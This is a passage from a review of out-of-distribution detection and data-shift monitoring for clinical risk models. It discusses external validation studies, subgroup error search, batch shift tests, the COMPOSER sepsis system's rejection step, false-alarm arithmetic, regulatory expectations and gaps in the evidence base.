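where f_dev and f_ext measure the patient's similarity to the development data and to the fifth hospital's data. Patients typical of the development hospitals then count for more. With these weights, the gap between internal and external performance shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4. This suggests that much of the loss there came from a different mix of patients, the kind of change that a detector can in principle find.

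At Hospital 5, a larger gap remained. Its death rate after weighting was 2.8%, compared with 3.4% in the development data, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that p(y | x) was different there. A uniform difference of that size would barely change the Brier score, since (0.034 − 0.028)² is less than 0.0001. If a different p(y | x) explains the gap, the link between features and death must have differed much more for some patients than for others. Those patients would resemble patients in the development data but receive bad predictions, and no detector based on features alone could identify them.

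Azizmalayeri also reports worse predictions for OOD patients in two other studies in the doctoral thesis, one on comparing the quality of intensive care units and one on predicting falls. The full thesis is under embargo until July 2028, and its public summary gives no effect sizes, so these studies add little to an estimate of how much worse the predictions are.

Registries compare the quality of intensive care units by the standardized mortality ratio, a use of prediction models in which no doctor sees an individual patient's risk. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* defines the ratio as the observed number of deaths divided by the number a risk model predicts for the unit's patients. Suppose a unit treats 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are unlike the model's development data. The model predicts 90 deaths among the other 900 patients, and 90 occur. It predicts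 10 deaths among the unusual 100, and 20 occur. The ratio is 110/100, or 1.10, so the unit appears to have 10% too many deaths, although the cause may be the model and not the care. If the model had overestimated the risk for some unusual patients and underestimated it for others, the errors could have cancelled out in the ratio while remaining just as large for each patient.

### Performance at new hospitals

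If every patient from another hospital counts as OOD, as in the database swaps, then studies that test models at new hospitals, usually called *external validation*, show how well models predict for flagged patients. An early comparison, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018), found the expected drop in performance on outside data and tried to measure its size.

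The largest estimate since then comes from *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), which found 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care from routine records. Only 84 tested their model at a hospital that had not contributed to its development, and 82 of these reported an AUROC. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052).

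An average loss of 0.037 is modest, given that a good detector would flag almost all of these patients. But results for individual models ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05. A detector that flagged everyone from a new hospital would therefore be a poor guide to error, because it would give the same warning whether a model had improved or become useless.

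The average may also overstate the effect of moving a model to a new hospital. Where a study had compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that performed best in internal validation. Part of that algorithm's lead is usually luck, and it would lose that part on any new data, even from the same hospital. The average may also understate the harm, because it measures only ranking. A model that doubled every patient's predicted risk at the new hospital would show no loss. Of the 84 studies, 70 used the American databases MIMIC or eICU and 36 used no other data, so the average is weaker evidence about moves between countries.

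Patients at a new hospital may also be less different than they seem. In *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care*, Spathis and Hyland (2022) tried to identify the hospitals in eICU that are truly OOD. They reasoned that if a hospital differs in ways that matter, a model trained with some of its data should predict better there than a model trained without any. When they left out one hospital at a time, training on data from the supposedly OOD hospitals did not improve predictions there. The experiments with withheld patient groups lacked this comparison, which is one reason the disagreement over emergency admissions remains unresolved.

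This supports the view that a difference in origin need not cause error, but it is weak evidence that hospitals are interchangeable. The confidence intervals were wide, probably because the average eICU hospital contributed fewer than 1,000 stays, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Whether a difference in origin matters also depends on the outcome being predicted. In Chicago, further training on local data greatly improved predictions of intensive care but not of death for the same patients.

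### Finding the errors directly

One can search directly for the patients whom a model predicts badly, without first asking whether they differ from the training data. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this, called AFISP, in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. It needs a trained model, a set of evaluation patients with known outcomes, and a list of characteristics that may define a subgroup, which can include ones the model does not use.

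AFISP first estimates each patient's expected loss, which is the model's average error for patients with the same characteristics. It uses an average because a single error may be due to chance, as when a patient correctly given a 5% risk of death dies. The method then selects the fraction α of patients with the highest expected loss and calculates the model's performance on them. Repeating this as α decreases from 1 toward 0 gives a curve that shows how far performance falls in smaller groups. Once performance falls below a chosen minimum, a second algorithm looks for short rules that describe the selected patients, such as "sepsis and anemia". Statistical tests then remove rules for subgroups in which performance is not clearly below the minimum.

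Subbaswamy and colleagues applied AFISP to a model that predicts deterioration on ordinary wards, using 91 patient characteristics, most of them other illnesses, from 60,998 admissions to five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 for the worst 5% of patients. Within the worst 10%, AFISP found 13 subgroups. The AUROC was 0.81 for 562 patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease, 0.83 for 306 with sepsis and acute respiratory failure, and 0.93 for 3,035 who had come from a nursing home. Checking one characteristic at a time would have missed nine of the 13 subgroups.

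An exhaustive search over pairs of characteristics found 748 poorly predicted subgroups, including all those AFISP found, but many of them described nearly the same patients. In simulations with one planted subgroup, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AFISP's advantage is speed when there are many characteristics.

None of these patients would usually count as OOD, since sepsis and lung disease are common in hospitals. They may be harder to rank because nearly all of them are very ill. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this explanation for the worst subgroup by adding more of its patients to the training data, keeping the rest fixed, and retraining the model. With 2,000 such patients, the subgroup's AUROC rose to about the level of many other subgroups, and the model also improved overall. At least part of the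 error therefore came from too little data, and an OOD detector should pick up that kind of uncertainty. Running several detectors on the 13 subgroups would show whether they do.

Because AFISP measures performance directly, it needs an outcome for every evaluation patient. It also cannot find a group that is missing from the evaluation data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that fails for patients with HIV, a failure that would go unnoticed in a dataset with no such patients. Methods that work without outcomes, such as the one in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), raise an alarm about a whole population. For the first patients with a new disease, a hospital would have neither the outcomes that AFISP requires nor enough cases to form a population, so the only available sign that predictions may be worse would be how these patients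 differ from earlier ones.

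## Evidence from hospital monitoring and deployed systems

Most changes in a hospital affect many patients at once, unlike the first cases of a new disease. For example, a laboratory may replace a test, or a nursing home may open nearby. A hospital can look for such changes with a batch shift test, which compares a group of recent patients with the training data but does not flag individuals.

### Why groups are easier to test than individuals

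Suppose this month's patients have blood pressures that average 0.2 standard deviations lower than those of the training patients, with the same spread. The difference is almost useless for telling whether an individual patient comes from the shifted group, because the best detector based on blood pressure alone would have a detection AUROC of 0.56. But the average of 1,000 patients has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or 0.032, standard deviations, so the gap is more than six standard errors and almost certainly real. With n patients, a gap of δ standard deviations equals δ√n standard errors, so a larger batch makes the test more powerful even though the detection AUROC stays at 0.56.

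A batch test can also detect changes that should not trigger a flag for any individual patient. If the share of patients from nursing homes doubles from 10% to 20%, each of them may still resemble many patients in the training data. But a batch of 1,000 patients would normally include about 100 from nursing homes, give or take 10, so 200 would clearly stand out.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested ways to detect shifts in retinal images in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. In one test, they trained a classifier to tell new images from old ones, then checked whether it did better than chance on images it had not seen. This test detected a shift toward patients with other illnesses 36% of the time with 10 test images and every time with 100. A shift in patients' sex was much harder to detect, and the test needed 30,000 training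 images to find it 79% of the time.

Monitoring patients in batches can be slow, and an alarm does not identify the patients whose predictions need checking. A ward that admits ten patients a day needs more than three months to collect a batch of 1,000. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) recommend monitoring for both shifts in a whole distribution, which usually reduce a model's performance gradually, and single abnormal inputs, which can cause a sudden and serious error.

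### Batch tests in seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied batch tests to hospital records in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. Their data covered 143,049 adults on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. A recurrent neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

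The test compares the network's outputs for two groups of patients, rather than their 91 features. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how similar pairs of patients are within and between the groups:

MMD² = (average similarity of two reference patients) + (average similarity of two recent patients) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference and a recent patient)

Subasri and colleagues chose a test that gives a result close to zero when two groups come from the same distribution. They chose it because it performed best on artificial shifts, which they created by adding noise and swapping features. They then tried it on real differences between patients, hospitals and periods.

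| Change | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger for younger groups |
| Sex | No |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute care hospital | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals used at community hospitals | No |
| Number of BNP tests (for heart failure) or D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at one hospital | Yes |
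| Switch to a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic, as a single period | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The COVID-19 results show how much window length matters. The first wave was short, and combining it with quieter months in the same window probably hid it.

The results for the two hospital types differed because the network learned from a different group of patients in each case, so the test compared different outputs, even though the difference between the two groups is the same in either direction. Comparing outputs has the advantage of ignoring changes that do not affect the predictions, but it can miss a new kind of patient whose predicted risks cover the same range as those of earlier patients.

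Some of the shifts coincided with worse predictions. For patients with respiratory disease, AUROC fell by 0.12 after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing. One passage in the paper places the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018, but another reverses the years.

Subasri and colleagues also simulated a system that retrains the model whenever the test detects a shift. They report that during the pandemic this raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with a model that never changed. That figure is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, whereas the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they list. The number may be a percentage or a misprint. The simulation supports retraining after an alarm, but not an improvement of that size.

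### The case for formal tests

The simulation moved its 14-day window forward one day at a time for 18 months, which gives about 540 tests. If nothing changed, one would expect about five false alarms at a p-value threshold of 0.01 and 27 at 0.05. Because neighboring windows share most of their patients, these alarms would tend to cluster and could look like a real event.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should know such error rates in advance. They describe current monitoring as manual and sporadic, and cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They propose two separate tests. One asks whether the patients have changed, and its null hypothesis is

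p₀ = p₁

where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions before and after deployment. The other asks whether performance M has fallen by more than an acceptable amount τ, and its null hypothesis is

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

They also recommend methods that limit false alarms when a hospital runs many tests at once or repeats them over time.

In the test for a change in patients, as in the comparisons of withheld groups, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant when the sample is large enough. Better error control cannot fix this, but reporting the size of the difference would help. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) provide free software for this, *dashi*, which expresses the distance between two periods or hospitals on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The performance test avoids the problem through τ, but it requires outcomes.

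### Disagreement as a sign of deterioration

The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, called D3M, tries to detect harmful shifts without outcomes. It relies on disagreement between predictions, like an ensemble, but measures it across a batch of patients:

1. **Train.** Researchers train a network whose last layer has a probability distribution over its outputs for each patient. The ordinary prediction ȳ is the most likely outcome after averaging over that distribution.
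2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of m familiar patients whom they kept out of training, and generate K alternative sets of predictions from the last layer. For each set, they calculate the share of patients whose alternative prediction ŷ differs from ȳ, and they keep the highest share: φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]. Repeating this with many batches shows which values of φ are normal.
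3. **Deploy.** They calculate φ for a batch of new patients in the same way, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a high percentile of the normal values.

Suppose φ exceeds 16% in only one in ten batches of 50 familiar patients. If the alternative predictions for a new batch differ for up to 11 of 50 patients, φ is 22% and the method raises an alarm. The method does not need the training data at this stage, which makes it easier to use where privacy rules restrict access to old records.

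The researchers first tested D3M on a public heart disease dataset, where models are known to predict less well when moved from one hospital to another. The table shows the share of batches for which D3M correctly raised an alarm, with the false alarm rate set at 10%.

| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
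| Classifier that separates old from new patients | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

With 10 patients, D3M did best but still missed most harmful shifts. It was not the best method with 20 or 50 patients, and its results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.33.

The second clinical test used records from general medicine wards to predict death within 14 days. The researchers do not name the dataset, but two of them also worked on the Toronto study, which predicted a similar outcome, so the patients may overlap. They trained a model on data from before 2018 and tested it on each six-month period after that. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added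 older patients to the test batches, performance clearly fell and every method detected the shift.

The result over time is more useful, because a hospital needs a monitor that doesn't raise an alarm when a change is harmless. The age result has another possible explanation. The last layer alone produces little disagreement, so the researchers draw each alternative prediction at random according to its probability. Without further adjustment, a patient with a 5% risk of death would receive a prediction of death in about 5% of draws, and one with a 20% risk in about 20%. φ would rise when patients are sicker, even if the model predicts their risks correctly. Older patients die more often, so the test cannot distinguish deterioration in the model from higher risk among patients. Testing batches of unusually sick patients aged 18 to 52 would provide a control.

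### A sepsis model that can decline to predict

COMPOSER, which a hospital has used in routine care, is the clearest example of a system that checks individual patients before making a prediction. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, up to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. Their data covered 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units at two American health systems, in San Diego and Atlanta.

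Every hour, the model takes a patient's latest vital signs and laboratory results and gives older measurements less weight. In Shashikumar and colleagues' formula, a day-old result keeps about 54% of its weight if the learned scaling factor is 1. A neural network then compresses the inputs into a representation h.

Next comes conformal prediction, a statistical method that here tests whether a new case fits a set of stored examples. COMPOSER has one set of M examples with sepsis and another set of M without. It measures how poorly a case fits by adding up its cosine similarities to the other examples and reversing the sign:

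η = −Σ (h · hⱼ) / (‖h‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

The p-value is the share of stored examples that fit their own set at least as badly as the new case. COMPOSER makes a prediction if the p-value exceeds 0.05 for either set, and otherwise labels the case indeterminate. For example, if 30 of 1,000 stored sepsis cases fit at least as badly as the new patient, the p-value for that set is 0.03. COMPOSER would still make a prediction if the p-value for the non-sepsis set were 0.12.

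Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of h, not its length, so an error that made every number in h ten times as large would not change how well the patient fits. The check may therefore miss some of the extreme inputs on which neural networks are most overconfident, although an error in one measurement would usually change the direction of h too.

| Setting | Hours without sepsis rejected | Hours with sepsis rejected |
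|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Each range covers three groups of patients, including one from Atlanta, a site not used to train the model. COMPOSER rarely rejected all of a patient's sepsis hours, which would mean missing the patient altogether. In the median group, this happened to 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

These rates are too high to represent unfamiliar patients alone. If the stored examples were a random sample of training patients, the test would reject at most about 5% of similar new patients. Shashikumar and colleagues instead selected examples with limited missing data and prediction error. They chose the cutoffs that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, giving more weight to missed cases. COMPOSER can therefore reject a familiar kind of patient because the record has gaps or because the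 model predicts poorly for similar patients. This may be better for patient care than pure OOD detection, but it means the rejection rate does not measure how many patients are OOD.

In intensive care in Atlanta, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, 85% fewer than the 0.296 from an ordinary neural network. The networks also differed in other ways, so we cannot attribute the whole reduction to the rejection step. Rejecting a quarter of the hours without sepsis at random would remove only about a quarter of the false alarms.

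The comparison also has an unexplained inconsistency. COMPOSER and the ordinary network had almost the same share of correct alarms, at 24.3% and 23.0%. Because the ordinary network raised almost seven times as many false alarms, it would have needed more than six times as many correct ones to reach 23.0%. That is impossible if COMPOSER caught 79% of sepsis hours, as the paper reports, so the figures are probably based on different ways of counting alarms.

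### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

In December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego began showing nurses an alert when COMPOSER's risk score passed a threshold. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

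In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after COMPOSER's launch. A statistical model of the earlier months, adjusted for factors such as age, season and the number of patients, predicted 11.4% without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to about 22 fewer deaths. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

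Much of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the actual fall was 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points of the estimated benefit come from a rise that the model predicted but that did not happen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not randomize patients and had no comparison group from the same months, and they acknowledge that the launch itself may have made staff more alert to sepsis.

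This study could not isolate the effect of the rejection step, because the launch introduced predictions, rejections, alerts and staff training together. Randomizing patients to the whole package would not have solved this problem. The researchers do not report how often the live system rejected a patient. They also studied only patients with sepsis, although the main purpose of rejection is to prevent false alarms for patients without it. A direct test would randomize patients to COMPOSER with or without the rejection step and count missed cases, false alarms and unnecessary antibiotics in both groups.

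The hospital combined these individual checks with monitoring of the whole population. A dashboard tracked the median of every input, and staff checked the model's sensitivity and the share of correct alerts every two weeks. They planned to retrain the model if performance fell too far, but had not needed to by the time of the study.

### The missing trial

Searches of PubMed and arXiv up to late 2026 found no prospective or silent trial that tested an OOD detector by itself on health records. The closest studies tested something else. In a silent trial, a system runs on current patients but staff do not see its output.

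Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues added a language model to COMPOSER and tested the system on 754 emergency visits in 2024 (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025). The language model read the clinical notes of patients whose risk scores were near the alarm threshold. The share of correct alarms rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. But a score near the threshold indicates a difficult decision rather than an unfamiliar patient, and the comparison does not measure the effect of the rejection step.

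In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025), Dam, de Bruin and colleagues studied Pacmed Critical, a product that three Dutch hospitals use to help decide when patients can leave intensive care. They trained autoencoders on each hospital's past patients and compared the resulting novelty scores with prediction performance. All the prediction models performed worse for the 1% of patients with the highest scores, but the researchers did not test the scores in live use.

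Their results also include an error that a detector could easily miss. At the Amsterdam university hospital, 2.2% of heart surgery patients died or returned to intensive care within a week, but the model from OLVG, another hospital, predicted that 8.5% would. OLVG also treats many heart surgery patients, so a detector trained there might well not flag the Amsterdam patients as unusual. Comparing predicted with observed risk would reveal this error once outcomes were available.

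A silent trial of an out-of-distribution detector would be feasible. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a London children's hospital ran a model silently for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, storing its predictions until the outcomes were known. A hospital could store novelty scores in the same way, then check how many patients the detector would have flagged and whether doctors reviewing the records considered those patients unusual.

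### How many alarms a hospital would get

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are out-of-distribution, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%. It correctly flags 19 patients (0.95 × 20) and wrongly flags 196 (0.20 × 980), so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

A 20% false positive rate is optimistic for near-OOD patients. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared detectors at 95% sensitivity in the care-unit test, the variational autoencoder flagged 72% of in-distribution patients, although it had the highest average AUROC. The table applies this and other rates to the same 1,000 patients.

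| False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 20% | 19 | 196 | 9% |
| 72% | 19 | 706 | 3% |

To make half of its flags correct, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 2%.

Some OOD research instead treats in-distribution patients as the positives when calculating the false positive rate. Under that definition, a rate of 72% would mean that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution patients but also 72% of OOD patients. It would raise only 49 false alarms but miss about 14 of the 20 OOD patients. The detector would not be acceptable as a safety check under either definition.

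The calculation assumes that each patient receives one score. A system that scores patients every hour has many more chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% false positive rate and independent scores, 71% of ordinary patients would receive at least one flag within a day. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag does. An alert interrupts a nurse or doctor, whereas a rejection like COMPOSER's can withhold the prediction. This is less disruptive, but staff may mistake a missing prediction for a low risk. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones, and suggest recommending further laboratory tests for some of the indeterminate ones. Batch tests cause far fewer interruptions, since a monthly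 test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise one false alarm every 20 months on average.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators expect manufacturers to monitor medical AI after its release. Dolin and colleagues write that FDA guidance on medical software emphasizes prospective, statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep checking that a product performs as well in use as it did in validation, according to Koch and colleagues. Neither the FDA nor the European authorities specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. A manufacturer could therefore choose batch tests, direct checks of outcomes or a detector for individual patients, and would have to justify that choice with the limited evidence available.

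## What the studies covered and what they left untested

In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues criticized earlier work for testing too few types of model and no novel patient groups. Later studies have tested more of both. The table lists 13 studies that scored individual patients for novelty and reported the results for patients unlike those in the training data. It leaves out batch shift tests, studies that looked only at familiar patients, and the embargoed studies in Azizmalayeri's thesis.

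One of the 13 comes from Mexico. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) trained a neural network on successive quarters of a COVID-19 dataset and used Monte Carlo dropout to flag patients from later quarters.

| Study | Data | Prediction task | Prediction models | Detectors | OOD patients | Effect on care measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
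| Ruhe and colleagues, 2019 | MIMIC-III (US) | Death in hospital | Bayesian neural network | Variance of predictions | Newborns; African American patients | No |
| Meijerink and colleagues, 2020 | MIMIC-III (US) | Death in hospital | Neural networks, logistic regression | Entropy; variational autoencoder | 13 withheld groups; corrupted values | No |
| Ulmer and colleagues, 2020 | MIMIC-III, eICU (US) | Death in hospital | Neural networks, logistic regression | Four uncertainty scores; two density models | 11 withheld groups; other database; corrupted values | No |
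| Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2021 | University hospital (Netherlands) | Death or readmission after intensive care | Not part of the test | Six, mostly density-based | Patients far from discharge or on organ support; COVID-19 | No |
| Avati and colleagues, 2021 | MIMIC-III (US), children's hospital (China) | Death in hospital; long stay | Seven types, including a random forest | Entropy | Other hospital; newborns; groups by sex and age | No |
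| Shashikumar and colleagues, 2021 | Two health systems (US) | Sepsis | Neural network | Conformal prediction | Patients from a site outside the training data | Only for the whole system |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2023 | eICU, MIMIC-IV (US) | Death in hospital | Three types of neural network | 24 | Groups by age, sex, ethnicity, admission type and care unit; other database; corrupted values | No |
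| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2024 | eICU, MIMIC-IV (US) | Death in hospital | Neural networks | Scores corrected for extreme activations | Other database; corrupted values | No |
| Dam and colleagues, 2025 | Three hospitals (Netherlands) | Death or readmission after intensive care | Boosted trees | Autoencoder | Patients from the other hospitals | No |
| Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025 | MIMIC-III (US) | Death in hospital | Transformers | Ensemble; SNGP | Scrambled records | No |
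| Burkhart and colleagues, 2025 | MIMIC-IV, University of Chicago (US) | Death in hospital and three others | Foundation model | Isolation forest | Chicago patients | No |
| *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance*, 2025 | COVID-19 records (Mexico) | COVID-19 classification | Neural network | Monte Carlo dropout | Patients from later quarters | No |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2026 | Heart registry (Netherlands) | Death within 30 days | Logistic regression | Autoencoder | Patients from a fifth hospital | No |

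### One hospital, one outcome and one circle of authors

Eight of the 13 studies used records from the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and the same eight predicted death in hospital. Three more predicted death within a fixed period, alone or combined with readmission. Nine studies used only intensive care records, and one other used both intensive care and emergency department records.

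The dependence on Boston matters because what counts as unusual varies between hospitals. Dam and colleagues trained an autoencoder at each of three Dutch hospitals and compared their scores for the same patients. For patients from OLVG in Amsterdam, the scores from OLVG's detector and Maasstad Hospital's detector in Rotterdam had a correlation of only 0.48. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, and excluding heart surgery patients raised the correlation to 0.87. A detector's results in Boston may therefore depend on which departments the hospital has.

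Giovanni Cinà is an author of eight of the 13 studies, most of them with colleagues at Pacmed or the Amsterdam university hospital. Pacmed sells prediction models, and the hospital is entitled to royalties from the company. These financial interests give no obvious reason to report that uncertainty scores fail, since a vendor would find it convenient if the model came with a detector. The studies' shared design choices are a larger concern. For their benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues reused Ulmer and colleagues' test with corrupted values and drew on their list of clinical variables, so a weakness in the test or the list would affect both sets of results.

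The other five studies give a more mixed picture of uncertainty scores. Avati and colleagues found severe overconfidence in some models but not in others. Lindenmeyer and colleagues found that an ensemble missed a third of the patients with swapped measurements, but the Mexican study reports success. The Burkhart and Shashikumar studies did not use the prediction model's uncertainty as the novelty score.

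None of the 13 studies is set in primary care. Two studies described earlier had suitable data (long-term records of UK patients in Li and colleagues, and Stanford outpatient records in Lopez-Martinez and colleagues), but neither included OOD patients. Apart from data from Mexico and one Chinese children's hospital, all the data in the 13 studies come from the United States and the Netherlands. No study used records from a low-income country, where hospitals may take fewer measurements and record them differently. The batch tests extend the coverage slightly, to general medicine wards in Toronto.

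### Which patients played the part of the unfamiliar

Researchers have now tested many more kinds of OOD patient than they had in 2019. The next table shows how many studies used each kind. Most studies are counted more than once.

| How the OOD patients differed | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Another hospital or database | 8 |
| Corrupted or scrambled values | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 4 |
| Sex | 4 |
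| Newborns instead of adults, or the reverse | 3 |
| Admission type | 3 |
| Diagnosis, including COVID-19 | 3 |
| Age among adults | 2 |
| Later period | 2 |
| Care unit | 1 |
| Treatment or stage of the stay | 1 |

Within a database, researchers almost always withheld patients by one attribute at a time. A model trained without women still learns from men of every age and diagnosis. Hospitals are more likely to see patients with unusual combinations of attributes, such as a young woman with a heart condition that appears only in elderly men in the training data. Each of her values may appear in the training data even though the combination does not, and Lindenmeyer and colleagues expect ensemble members to agree in such gaps. Their swapped measurements imitate these combinations, but artificially. Testing at another hospital changes many attributes at once, but it also changes the equipment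 and charting.

Small numbers are probably one reason why nobody in the table withheld a combination. The MIMIC-III cohort has 21,139 stays, of which 9,510 were by women, 2,016 by Black patients and 965 by patients with epilepsy or convulsions. If these traits were independent, about 41 stays would belong to Black women with epilepsy. When a detector is no better than chance and the comparison group is large, the standard error of its detection AUROC is roughly

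1 / √(12n)

where n is the number of OOD patients. For 41 patients this gives 0.045, so a useless detector could easily score anywhere from 0.41 to 0.59. Researchers could reduce this error by withholding many small combinations in turn and pooling the results.

Rare diseases raise the same difficulty. None of the diagnoses that Meijerink and colleagues withheld is rare, and the smallest group had 319 stays. Some methods deliberately remove rare patients from the training data. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025) used three datasets from routine care in Brazil. They calculated each training patient's "instance hardness", which is 1 minus the average probability that several algorithms give to the patient's actual outcome. They then trained the model without the hardest patients and let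 it reject new predictions with low confidence.

Valeriano and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out patients can discard rare but informative cases, and they rely on the rejection step to catch similar patients later. It is unclear whether that step does so, because a model may be confident about a kind of patient it was not trained on. The filtered patients could be used to test this, since they are in effect a withheld group that combines many attributes.

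None of the 13 studies in the table withheld pregnant patients or a group defined by language or insurance. Other studies may have tested such groups, perhaps in fairness research that uses different terms. Both MIMIC databases record language and insurance, so testing groups defined by either would need no new data. A detector might have little basis for telling such groups apart, though, since patients who speak different languages can have the same vital signs.

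Pregnancy would be a harder and more informative test. Creatinine normally falls during pregnancy, so a value that is ordinary for other adults can indicate kidney trouble in a pregnant patient. If pregnancy is not among the model's inputs, a detector that uses only those inputs may not flag the patient, because the value resembles those in the training data.

Three studies included children, counting newborns, but always in contrast to adults. No study in the table trained a model on children and withheld some of them as the out-of-distribution group, although a children's hospital would need to know whether its model can detect an unusual child.

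### Mostly neural networks

Ten of the 13 studies used neural networks as the prediction model, some alongside logistic regression. The variety of networks has grown considerably since 2020 and now includes transformers and a foundation model. Boosted trees are a notable gap, because they are a common choice for tables of clinical data. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The discharge model Pacmed Critical uses XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees, but Dam and colleagues paired it with an autoencoder and did not test the model's own uncertainty.

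Searches up to late 2026 found no study that evaluated the uncertainty of boosted trees as an OOD detector on health records, although they could have missed such a test in a paper on another subject. Valeriano and colleagues used the uncertainty of XGBoost ensembles to reject unreliable predictions rather than to detect OOD inputs. The closest result for trees comes from Avati and colleagues, who found that a random forest identified Chinese children as OOD better than SNGP did when both were trained on American adults.

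Trees can be expected to behave differently because they sort patients by fixed cutoffs. If the highest cutoff for heart rate in any tree is 130, then heart rates of 131 and 850 lead to the same prediction and the same disagreement within an ensemble. A tree ensemble's confidence, unlike a ReLU network's, must stay constant beyond the last cutoff, so a larger typing error would be neither harder nor easier to detect than a smaller one.

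*Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* tested models on data from laboratory-grown cancer cells, shifting the inputs by growing amounts. The disagreement among the trees of a random forest stayed almost flat until the shift passed 0.4 on the study's scale, then rose suddenly. An ensemble of neural networks responded even to small shifts. The researchers suggest that the trees' fixed cutoffs may explain the forest's delayed response. If patients' records behave the same way, tree ensembles could miss the moderate changes that a new disease is likely to produce.

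*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), a general machine learning paper, tested ensembles of ten boosted models for OOD detection. It used default settings and randomly subsampled half the data to make the members differ. This experiment has not been repeated with the withheld groups from MIMIC-III, though it would take far less computation than the neural networks did.

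The trees can also be used to measure similarity between patients. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, record where each sample ends up in every tree and compare these positions. Their method judges a whole set of samples at once, so it is closer to a test for shift in a batch than to a way of flagging individual patients.

### Missing values, calendar time and thresholds

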